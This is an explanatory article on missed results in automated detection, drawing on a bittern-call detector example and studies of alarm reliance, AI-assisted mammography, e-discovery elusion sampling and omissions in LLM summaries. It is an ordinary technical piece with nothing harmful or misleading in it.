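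Poor arithmetic does not explain this, since o3 always chose correctly when asked which of four houses was closest to another. Unstable answers were not the main problem either. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. The written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, pointed to a possible cause. In the 30 examples that Mayne and colleagues read, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other model had made the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on the house task only from 21% to 23%.

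In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found better results for large models. They asked ten models to edit film reviews until their verdict switched between positive and negative, and to edit sentences until the logical relation between them changed. Averaged over three ways of asking, the smallest Llama model succeeded with 4% of the reviews and the largest with 89%. Across all the tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

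The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model can reverse its verdict on a film by replacing "dull" with "engaging", even if it can't identify exactly how much praise is enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but not whether a smaller edit would also have worked, so their measure can't detect the unnecessarily large edits that Mayne and colleagues found. Their models also belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are well behind the best models of 2026. Whether the best models can more accurately identify how much change is needed is an open question.

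Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a more convincing explanation can be less accurate. In one version of the test, the model listed the words that had led to its verdict, then changed only those. These edits were usually smaller and more closely matched the words that people had marked as evidence, so a reader comparing them with her own reasoning would have preferred them. But for the largest Qwen model, the share of edited reviews that reversed the verdict fell from 94% to 83%.

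*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies an easier test. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts its answer to a similar question. If the explanation reflects how the model behaves, the observer should predict better with it. The paper concludes that models' explanations help. This finding is compatible with the failures above. "I refused because the income was low and there was a missed payment" would help an observer guess that the model would approve someone with an income of 150, but not whether it would approve someone with an income of 74.

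An engineer who needs the exact figure can find it by testing the model at different incomes. If the bank's model refuses the applicant at an income of 50 and approves her at 100, the engineer can try 75, which is still too low, then 87.5, and keep halving the gap. After six tests, the engineer knows the limit is between 75.8 and 76.6. This works if the decision changes only once as income rises. With several inputs, the number of combinations grows quickly, and for a model with 461 inputs, like the one in Colorado, somebody has to decide which few are worth varying.

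## How do people act when a system misses things?

The volunteer in the marsh must decide what to do with the 300 clips that the software flagged and how far to trust that it was right not to flag the other 9,700. Research on warning systems treats these as separate decisions. *Compliance* means acting on an alarm. *Reliance* means relaxing when there is no alarm. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes this as accepting the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. This meaning is narrower than the one in "appropriate reliance", which covers a person's response to any result.

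In principle, the decision to act on a flag should depend on the software's precision, which is 53%, and the decision to ignore an unflagged clip should depend on the chance that it is empty, which is 99.6%. If an engineer removed 60 of the 140 false alarms, precision would rise to 67%, but the chance that an unflagged clip is empty would still be 99.6%. The volunteer should then act on flags more readily but treat unflagged clips as before.

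### Alarms that cry wolf and alarms that stay silent

People don't keep the two decisions this separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when its needle left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. The needle left the range 40 times over 80 trials.

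One group had a spoken alarm that was always right. A second group's alarm caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms. A third group's alarm was never false but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The fourth group had no alarm. Participants knew which kind of error to expect, and a green or red flash after each trial showed whether their own answer was right.

| Alarm | Telling failures from normal readings (higher is better) | Seconds to respond to a failure | Seconds to respond after a correct alarm |
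|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 | – |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 | 1.69 |

People whose alarm often missed failures still responded to it as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. When it was silent, they watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures it had missed. But this vigilance also led them to report a failure in 18% of the trials where the alarm was rightly silent, compared with 7% for people with a perfect alarm. It also worsened their joystick control, with errors averaging 182, compared with about 100 to 130 for people with a perfect alarm or none.

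False alarms did more damage. People hesitated after correct alarms, presumably to check the gauge, and still accepted 35% of the false ones. Their joystick errors averaged 243, although the difference from the group with misses could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues measured these errors before any alarm or failure had occurred in the trial, so people seem to have watched the gauge even while the alarm was silent. They had no reason to, because this alarm never missed a failure. Perhaps false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people stop trusting the whole system.

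*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had already reported signs of this in pilots' eye movements. When false alarms were frequent, pilots looked more at the monitored gauges and less at their other tasks. The separation also failed in the other direction in at least one other experiment, where misses made people slightly less ready to act on alarms.

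Distrusting an unreliable system occasionally protects people. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) reports that people looking for road hazards ignored the warnings when the system gave false alarms as well as missing hazards. It also cites a driving simulator study in which false alarms helped, because people who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed something critical.

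### Why experience teaches users little about misses

The students could learn what their alarm had missed because the screen told them every 30 seconds whether they had answered correctly. Users of real systems rarely get such feedback. If the volunteer plays all 300 flagged clips, which takes 25 hours, she will find 140 false alarms. If she spends another 25 hours playing 300 random unflagged clips, she should expect to find about one missed bittern, and she has a 29% chance of finding none. She could easily conclude that the software raises many false alarms but misses almost nothing, even though it misses a fifth of the bittern clips.

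In breast cancer screening, doctors may not learn for years that they missed a cancer. They diagnose some missed cancers as *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), the German screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two doctors read every set of images.

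People also watch a system less carefully when it seldom fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task without it. Less careful watching can cancel part of an improvement in the system. Suppose software misses 20% of bittern clips and its user catches half of those, so 10% stay lost. If a new version misses only 10% but the user catches just one in five of those, 8% stay lost. Halving the software's misses has then reduced the number of lost clips by only a fifth.

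### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The best-known evidence of harm from misses comes from mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas, and a trained reader decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without a CAD program, and the marks had no clear effect on their average accuracy.

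In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) suspected that this average might hide what happened when the software failed. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

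| What the software did with the cancer | Called back by readers with CAD (%) | Called back by readers without CAD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 81 | 90 |
| Marked only other areas | 53 | 66 |
| Marked nothing | 21 | 46 |

When the software marked nothing on the images, readers using it called back fewer than half as many of the women with cancer as readers without it did. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Leaving these out raised the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with the software and 54% without it, so the gap remained.

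Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers without CAD also did 9 percentage points better on the cancers that the software had marked, which could be due to chance or to their being better readers. Subtracting those 9 points from the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers leaves 16 points. This correction is crude, but it suggests that differences between the groups don't explain the whole gap.

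When the software left no marks, readers may have searched less thoroughly, or they may have seen something odd and decided it was harmless because it was unmarked. The software's makers intended it only to help readers find suspicious areas, not to judge them. But it marked so many harmless areas, about two per case, that an image without marks could seem more informative than one with them.

Few readers seem to have noticed how much the software was missing. All 20 had used it in the earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones.

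### What current screening systems do

Whether such software helps overall depends on how often it misses cancers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mark raises a reader's chance of finding a cancer by 5 percentage points, while the absence of a mark lowers it by 25. If the software marks 90% of cancers, the share of cancers that readers find rises by 2 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 25). If it marks only a third, as in the British experiment, the share falls by 15 points. With these effects, the software has to mark more than 83% of cancers for readers to find more than they would without it.

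Recent trials of AI have found a net gain. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each examination. In the AI group, a second radiologist read it only if the AI rated the risk as high. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

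Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that were found then or later, compared with 73.8% for screening without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women got a clear result. There were 1.55 interval cancers (those found between screenings) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

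These results are reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, in which a low score from the AI removes one of the two human checks. Radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI had not marked them, and gains elsewhere could have outweighed those losses.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as "normal", and radiologists saw the tags only if they chose to use the AI's viewer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

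Radiologists using the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag. The tagged examinations may have been easier, and nobody timed the radiologists who worked without the viewer. But radiologists also found cancer less often in tagged examinations when they could see the tag (20 cancers in 154,891 examinations) than when they could not (25 in 107,164). At the rate without visible tags, they would have found about 36 cancers in the 154,891 examinations, so the tags may have led them to miss about 16. These are raw counts, and radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the difference may have another cause.

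Even if the tags did cause this loss, another feature of the viewer probably outweighed it. When a radiologist judged an examination to be clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer displayed an alert. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting such alerts, though the second radiologist would have caught some of these anyway. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection with AI would still have been 16.7% higher than without it, compared with the actual 17.6%.

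This alert appears only after the radiologist has searched the image, so its absence can't shorten the search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) supports showing it in that order. When marks served only to confirm a search, people missed 21% of cancers, compared with 32% in another version of the task, and raised no more false alarms, though the two figures come from separate experiments. A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD hid the AI's results from the radiologists. Examinations with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious.

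False alarms from AI can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers looked at brain scans on which AI had falsely marked aneurysms. The share of scans they rated as completely unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. A false mark at least shows readers where to look, and an expert can then see that nothing is wrong there.

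*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how often radiologists correct false alarms and missed cancers. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). They corrected false alarms more often, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance. Also, a cancer that one reader has missed is probably hard for the next reader to find.

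### Omissions in text

Omissions in an AI summary of a patient's record are probably harder for a doctor to notice than false statements. The summary is meant to save her from reading the record, so she usually doesn't have it open, whereas a radiologist who doubts the software has the whole image in view.

Suppose a doctor has a patient record that takes 30 minutes to read and a summary of it containing ten claims that each take a minute to check. She can check them all in 10 minutes, and if the summary mentions a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have, she will find the mistake. If the summary leaves out a real allergy, all ten claims can be correct, and she will discover the omission only by reading the record or asking the patient. Checking thoroughly for omissions therefore takes as long as working without the summary.

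Search answers and code reviews have the same weakness. If an answer draws on five web pages and leaves out a sixth that contradicts them, the reader can open only the five. If an AI reviewer comments on three functions but not a fourth, the programmer may take this as approval of the fourth, much as some readers of mammograms may have taken the absence of marks to mean that an odd-looking area was harmless.

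The experiments on hedges and shaded words tested whether people noticed wrong answers. To test whether people notice omissions as often as errors, researchers could put one false statement in some summaries, remove one equally important fact from others, and count how often readers catch each. They should test readers both with and without the original document, since access to it probably makes more difference for omissions.

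### Does disclosing errors damage useful trust?

One objection to telling users about a system's errors is that they may stop trusting it even when it is right. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most studies find that people use alarm systems too little, so a person and a system together often do worse than the system would alone.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, show how noticing a system's errors can unsettle people. Their program, the E-meter, judged how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up the emotional weight of its words. Some people saw only a gauge for the whole text, while others also saw each word coloured according to its effect, which exposed mistakes such as counting "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled".

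In a first study with 12 students, the colours helped some of them understand a program that had baffled them. But one student had already guessed, almost correctly, that the program compared the numbers of positive and negative words. After seeing the colours, the student began to doubt this theory, and the student's remark about this doubt became the paper's title.

A second study, with 41 people recruited online, measured the effect. If *g* is the gap between a person's own rating of the text and the program's, the results give these estimates of how accurate the program seemed:

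gauge only: 7.0 − 1.7 × *g*

gauge and coloured words: 5.6 − 0.7 × *g*

When the program agreed with the writer (*g* = 0), the colours lowered its perceived accuracy from 7.0 to 5.6. When it was off by 3 points, they raised it from 1.8 to 3.5, because people could see what it was doing. The colours made no difference at a gap of about 1.3 points.

Some loss of confidence was justified, since the program was typically wrong by about 16 points on a scale of 100. People who saw only a gauge whose reading happened to match their own judgment thought too highly of the program. Springer and Whittaker measured opinions, not decisions, so their study doesn't show that anyone used the program less sensibly after seeing its mistakes. They also showed people every small error behind a single result, which is different from telling them in advance what a system tends to miss.

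The students with the joysticks did know about their alarm's faults in advance. Those who expected misses watched the gauge more closely when the alarm was silent but still acted on alarms without hesitation. However, every student with a faulty alarm was told about its faults, and they would soon have learned the same thing from the flashes after each trial, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of being told.

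Sossavi and colleagues tested one kind of disclosure, telling radiologists whether an AI or a person had made the first reading. When the radiologists knew this, they corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not. They also dismissed 13 real cancers that the AI had marked, which is the kind of harm at issue in the objection. But seven of these dismissals happened with disclosure and six without, so disclosure did not obviously cause them. All four radiologists had read a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures, so we can't tell from the study whether that summary helped. Blanchard and colleagues cite more direct evidence for describing an AI's weak points, but it concerns errors in general, not misses in particular.

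A description of typical misses is also more useful in practice than a general warning. If the volunteer learns only that the software misses a fifth of the bittern clips, she can either ignore this or listen for 20 hours for each one she recovers. If she learns that it mostly misses calls on windy nights, and that 30 of the 40 missed clips are among 500 unflagged clips from those nights, she could play all 500 in about 42 hours, or less than an hour and a half for each bittern clip. She could still trust almost completely that the unflagged clips from calm nights contain no bitterns.

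## How can missed results be counted and found?

To learn whether the software mostly misses bitterns on windy nights, somebody has to find some of the bitterns it missed. Checking the flagged clips doesn't help, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two cases with identical reported results. For example, the software could flag the same 300 clips in two marshes, and a person could confirm the same 160. The other 9,700 clips might contain no bitterns in one marsh and a bittern in every clip in the other. Someone who plays only the flagged clips hears the same thing in both marshes, so she can't put any useful limit on the number of misses.

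### Sampling what the software left out

Suppose the volunteer plays 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged clips, picked at random, and hears a bittern in four of them. If the same share of all the unflagged clips contain one, the software missed

(4 ÷ 1,000) × 9,700 = 39 clips.

The estimate is close to the true number, 40, but she was lucky. Another 1,000 clips could easily have contained two bitterns or seven. The 95% interval, which allows for this kind of luck, runs from about 11 missed clips to 99. Recall is 160 ÷ (160 + missed clips), so its 95% interval is 62% to 94%. Playing the 1,000 clips took her 83 hours, and playing four times as many would only roughly halve the width of the interval.

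Finding no bitterns would not mean that there were none to find. If 29 of the 9,700 clips contained a bittern, a randomly chosen clip would have a 99.7% chance of being empty, and the chance of drawing 1,000 empty clips in a row would be about 5%. With 95% confidence, the volunteer could therefore say only that the software missed no more than about 29 clips. The general formula for the highest plausible share of misses after *n* empty clips is

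1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples of this kind can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a program leaves out 70,000 sentences, and a person reads 300 of them without finding a relevant one. At 97.5% confidence, the program could still have missed up to 853 relevant sentences. If the person had found one relevant sentence in the sample, that limit would rise to 1,287.

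They also show that no method of choosing clips can greatly reduce the work. To rule out ten or more misses among the 9,700 clips, the volunteer would have to spend more than 200 hours playing about 2,500 of them and find none.

The estimate is valid only if the engineer finalizes the software before anyone examines the sample. If she lowers the threshold to catch the four bitterns in the sample, the new version will look better than it is when tested on the same 1,000 clips, so she needs a fresh sample to test it.

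The volunteer's own mistakes also affect the estimate. If she wrongly hears a bittern in one of every 500 empty clips, she will report two that don't exist, half of her total of four. A second person should therefore listen to those four clips, which takes only 20 minutes. Bitterns she overlooks are harder to correct for. If she overlooks one in five, the sample probably contained five instead of the four she heard, and the software probably missed about 49 clips instead of 39.

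### Missing documents in lawsuits

American lawyers use this method in lawsuits, where each side must hand over relevant documents and often searches for them with keywords or a classifier. They use the term *elusion* for the share of left-out documents that are relevant. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a judge who ordered such a test to measure "the known unknown", although the defendants objected that it would be costly.

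The usual sample is about 2,400 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), which describes the field's "odd fixation" with the number 2,399, that many documents are enough to estimate elusion within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. But 2% of the 9,700 unflagged clips is 194, almost as many as all the bittern clips in the marsh. Quoting such margins also misleads people into thinking they apply to recall, according to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021).

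The actual interval is usually narrower than 2 percentage points when relevant items are rare. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, gives an example in which a sample of 1,078 documents contains three relevant ones. Elusion is then between 0.06% and 0.81%, and recall is between 83% and 99%.

A search can miss most of the relevant documents even when only a small share of the documents it leaves out are relevant. In a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL, Deal Genius handed over 54 documents after a keyword search. It then checked 2,397 of the documents the search had left out and found two more relevant ones. According to FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, the official who settled the dispute in July 2023 calculated a rate of 0.08%, or about 530 relevant documents among 662,502. Because this estimate rested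 on only two documents, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

O2COOL then proposed a new search term, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. The sample covered about 0.4% of the documents left out, so it had an 89% chance of containing none of those 28. We should therefore expect their absence, although the official took it as a reason to doubt the sample. His decision to order a further search was still sensible, because a good search term finds missing documents much faster than random sampling does.

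### Misses that happen after the search

A sample of unflagged items also leaves out correct results that the software flagged but a person then rejected. Suppose the volunteer mistakes 20 of the 160 correctly flagged bitterns for wind. She reports 140, estimates from her sample that the software missed 39, and concludes that the search found 78% of the bittern clips. It actually found 140 out of 200, or 70%.

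ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* argues that this error is common and often large. It cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which a classifier chose documents for contract reviewers to read. A sample of the documents it discarded contained nothing relevant, which gave a recall of 100%. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the documents had been sorted, recall was only 64%. Reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the classifier had learned from those mistakes.

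In five comparisons from a 2024 study, sampling only the unread documents gave recall estimates of 40% to 94%, while sampling from every group gave estimates of 24% to 69%. ACEDS selected these comparisons, and its article is by someone who works for a company in this business and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. But the article's reasoning is sound, and a court accepted it in April 2025 when it ordered a defendant in an insulin-pricing case to sample from the full set of documents. In the marsh example, a second person would need to play some of the clips the volunteer had accepted, some she had rejected, and a sample of the unflagged ones.

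### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists often estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method works with two detectors. Suppose one finds 160 bittern calls and another finds 150, with 120 calls in common, after a person has removed the false alarms. The second detector found 120 of the first one's 160 calls, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the calls, the total is 150 ÷ 0.75 = 200. As a formula,

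total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both = (160 × 150) ÷ 120 = 200.

Together the detectors found 190 different calls, so about ten went undetected. The volunteer gets this estimate without listening to any clips that neither detector flagged.

However, the method assumes that a call missed by one detector is no harder than any other for the second to find. Suppose the marsh has another 50 calls that are too faint for either detector. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 200, although the marsh has 250 calls. The first detector's recall appears to be 80% when it is 64%.

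The estimate is also too low if some calls are merely harder to detect than others. Suppose there are 100 calls on calm nights, of which each detector finds 90, and 100 on windy nights, of which each finds 40. If the detectors' misses are unrelated within each group, both detectors find 81 of the same calls on calm nights and 16 on windy ones.

| | Found by each detector | Found by both | Estimated total |
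|---|---|---|---|
| Calm nights | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Windy nights | 40 | 16 | 100 |
| All nights together | 130 | 97 | 174 |

Separate estimates for calm and windy nights add up to the right total, while the combined estimate is 26 too low. Separating the nights works only if the engineer knows what makes calls hard to hear. Two detectors trained on the same recordings are likely to miss the same calls for reasons she hasn't thought of. A person listening to a random selection of clips, or a second microphone in another part of the reed bed, would make a better second detector. If each detector tends to find the calls the other misses, they find fewer calls in common and the estimate is too high.

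*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related population estimate to decide when reviewers have found enough of the relevant documents. A cautious version uses the 95% interval instead of the best estimate. In simulations, it reached a recall similar to that of earlier methods with less reading. The method needs its own way of choosing documents, because the usual practice of showing reviewers the most promising ones first doesn't produce the data the formula requires.

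### Checking near misses and uncertain negatives

An estimate of 40 missed clips doesn't identify which clips they are. They are usually easiest to find just below the threshold. The volunteer can sort the unflagged clips by score and play them, starting with the highest, until she finds too few bitterns to justify the time.

If several models classify each input, an engineer can also use their combined output to choose which negative results a person should check. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried this with photographs of the retina in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*. Their models screened for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, that was serious enough to need a referral. A doctor would normally see only the images that the models marked as diseased, but in this scheme would also see the "healthy" images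 about which the models were least certain.

The following results are averages over several ensembles of ten models each. The number of images sent to the doctor increases with each row.

| "Healthy" images to recheck | Images with missed disease | Share with missed disease (%) | Reduction in misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 581 | 286 | 49 | 9 |
| 1,088 | 459 | 42 | 16 |
| 2,285 | 820 | 36 | 29 |
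| 3,843 | 1,164 | 30 | 41 |
| 5,169 | 1,402 | 27 | 50 |

At the middle setting, more than a third of the rechecked images showed disease, and the number of misses fell by 29%. Further checks found disease less often. Rechecking 5,169 images instead of 3,843 uncovered 238 more cases, or about one in every six extra images. Tan and colleagues don't describe having doctors reread the images, so the reductions show what might be possible with reliable readers, whereas real doctors would overlook some of the disease.

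The researchers compared two ways of choosing the uncertain images. One picks images where the models' average score is closest to the threshold, and the other picks those where the models disagree most. Choosing by average score worked better. At the middle setting, 36% of the images chosen this way showed missed disease, compared with 31% of those chosen by disagreement. Choosing by disagreement leaves out images that every model scores at about 50%.

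Of the 5% of images with the most uncertain scores, 73% showed moderate disease, compared with 15% of the whole collection. Less than 4% showed severe or very advanced disease. A clinic may want this focus on moderate disease, since early disease is easy to miss and worth treating. But if the models gave a severe case a score near zero, this scheme would leave it unchecked.

Misses made with high certainty are hard to find. Reviewing near misses would recover the 18 missed bittern clips that scored just under the threshold. But the eight with scores near zero would be at the bottom of a list sorted by score, and the five that never reached the software have no score. An ensemble wouldn't help either if all its models had learned to detect frogs instead of bitterns.

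### Looking where another system disagrees

A second system can find such misses because its scores don't depend on how certain the first one was. In the two-detector example, the second found 30 calls that the first missed. Suppose each of those calls was in a separate clip, and the second detector also raised false alarms on 70 clips that the first had not flagged. The volunteer would then have 100 clips to play. At five minutes each, she would spend about 17 minutes per bittern clip found, compared with about 20 hours per clip if she searched all the unflagged clips. Both detectors would still miss ten calls, so she would need a random sample to learn about those.

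Gaps in the reported results sometimes point to missed ones. ACEDS suggests that lawyers use AI to look through the documents they receive for gaps in the dates, for people who took part in important emails but whose own files nobody searched, and for phrases such as "see attached" with no attachment. The volunteer could look for nights when one microphone recorded ten bitterns and the next one along recorded none. A gap doesn't prove that anything is missing, but she can use it to choose which recordings to listen to.

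### Explaining why a system found nothing

Most methods for explaining a detector's results start from something it has detected. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, tried to explain negative results instead. Their detector searches ultrasound images of the thyroid gland for nodules, or lumps. It first proposes many boxes that might contain a nodule, then selects which, if any, to keep. If it keeps none, the usual methods have no detection to start from, but the proposed boxes still exist.

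The researchers made two kinds of map from these boxes. One colours each point in the image by the number of boxes that cover it. The other uses the centres of the boxes to estimate where the boxes are most concentrated. When the detector found no nodule, both maps showed the boxes gathered around the edge of the image, and the researchers concluded that the detector had not focused on anything inside.

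They describe the same pattern for images without a nodule and for images where the detector missed one, so a doctor who sees this pattern can't tell whether to trust the negative result. A map might be more useful when the boxes cluster around a spot that the detector then rejected, because the doctor would know where to look again.

Sixteen people rated the explanations, including three radiologists, six medical students and six AI scientists. They preferred the map that counted boxes. But the survey included only one question about a missed nodule and showed people the correct answer, so it didn't test whether either map would help anyone find a nodule the detector had missed. A clearer explanation would be of little use to a patient if it made her doctor more willing to accept a wrong "no nodule" result.

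### When the answer key is wrong

All these measurements depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Wen, Elwazir and colleagues (2019) checked what happens when the answer key is unreliable in *Adapting and evaluating a deep learning language model for clinical why-question answering*. Their system read notes about patients and either answered questions, such as why a doctor had rescheduled a test, or declined to answer. A cardiologist reviewed 100 apparent misses, in which the key had an answer but the system had either declined or given an answer that shared no words with the key's.

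| What the cardiologist found | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question made no sense, or the notes did not answer it | 14 |
| The system's answer was as good as the key's, or better | 18 |
| Both the system and the key were wrong | 7 |
| The system gave a wrong answer or found no suitable one | 42 |
| The system had the right answer but ranked declining above it | 19 |

About a third of the apparent misses (the first two rows) were not system errors. In one case, the answer in the key was "sepsis" and the system's answer was "bacteremia", which the cardiologist accepted as equivalent. In another, the key listed a raised white blood cell count as the reason for an antibiotic prescription, while the system listed the patient's pneumonia, which the cardiologist thought was the better answer.

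The 19 questions in the last row are near misses. An engineer could recover some of these answers by making the system less likely to decline, but it would then probably answer more questions that the notes don't settle.

A program had generated most of the questions and answers from templates, so this key was probably worse than one written by hand. The reviewers also checked only the cases where the system and the key disagreed. If both left out the same fact, nobody would have noticed, and the system's recall would look better than it was. To measure recall fairly, an engineer should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree.

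### Measuring omissions by language models

To measure omissions in a summary, someone has to read the original document and list what the summary should contain. If a patient's record has 20 facts that a doctor needs and the summary includes 17, its recall is 85% and its omission rate is 15%. Both rates depend heavily on the list. If one person counts a drug and its dose as one fact and another counts them as two, they will get different rates for the same summary.

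A low omission rate per fact can still affect many patients. If a model leaves out 3% of the necessary facts, and omissions are independent, 46% of summaries with 20 such facts will lack at least one (1 − 0.97²⁰). A missing penicillin allergy also has the same weight in the average as a missing appointment. A hospital would learn more from separate rates for allergies, current drugs and test results, and from the share of summaries that have a dangerous omission.

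In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program picks out passages from a collection, and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer can omit a fact because the program didn't find the passage containing it or because the model didn't use that passage. An engineer can tell which happened by checking whether the fact appears in the passages the model received. If it doesn't, changing the model's instructions won't help find it.

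Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the sampling method for unflagged items also applies to passages that a search left out. But relevant passages may be very rare. If one passage in 100,000 contradicts an answer, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including one. It is often easier to take passages already known to be relevant and count how many the search finds, although these may be easier to find than the rest.

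An engineer can also test whether small changes to relevant passages, such as rewording or the spelling errors that scanning produces, cause the search to miss them. Suppose she makes a set of altered versions of each of 300 known relevant passages, and the search finds every version. Then the share of relevant passages with at least one version that the search would miss is probably no more than 1.2%. This limit covers only the kinds of change she tried, so it doesn't apply to passages in another language.

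### What users can learn about misses

A user doesn't need all these calculations, but some of the findings could help her. The marsh software might give the volunteer the following information along with its 300 flags. The example again uses invented numbers, with 60 of the 200 bittern clips coming from windy nights.

| Information | Example | What the volunteer could do |
|---|---|---|
| What the software searched | 250 of the 10,000 clips never reached it | Ask the engineer to run them again |
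| Recall by type of case | 93% on calm nights, 50% on windy nights | Listen to more clips from windy nights |
| Near misses | 108 clips scored between 0.4 and 0.5 | Play those clips first |
| Estimated number of misses | About 39, but possibly 11 to 99 | Decide whether the search is thorough enough |

The first line takes almost no work to produce, because software can count its inputs. It also prevents a common misunderstanding, since "no bitterns found" means little if the recorder was off. For a language model, the equivalent would be a list of the documents it opened and those it failed to open. Near misses are also easy to show. Measuring recall for each type of case takes more work, because each type needs enough labelled examples. The four bitterns in the volunteer's sample are far too few to measure recall separately for calm and windy nights.

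European law will require part of this information for some systems. The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring, lending and medicine. The instructions for use that providers supply with these systems must include the level of accuracy and how it was measured. Providers must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. These instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank, so a patient or loan applicant may never see them.

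The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act does not say that providers must report recall. The bittern detector would not count as high-risk, but it shows why the choice of measure matters. It is right about 98.2% of the clips, which is hardly more often than a program that never flags anything would be. A provider that reported only this kind of accuracy would give a hospital almost no idea how many cancers its system misses.
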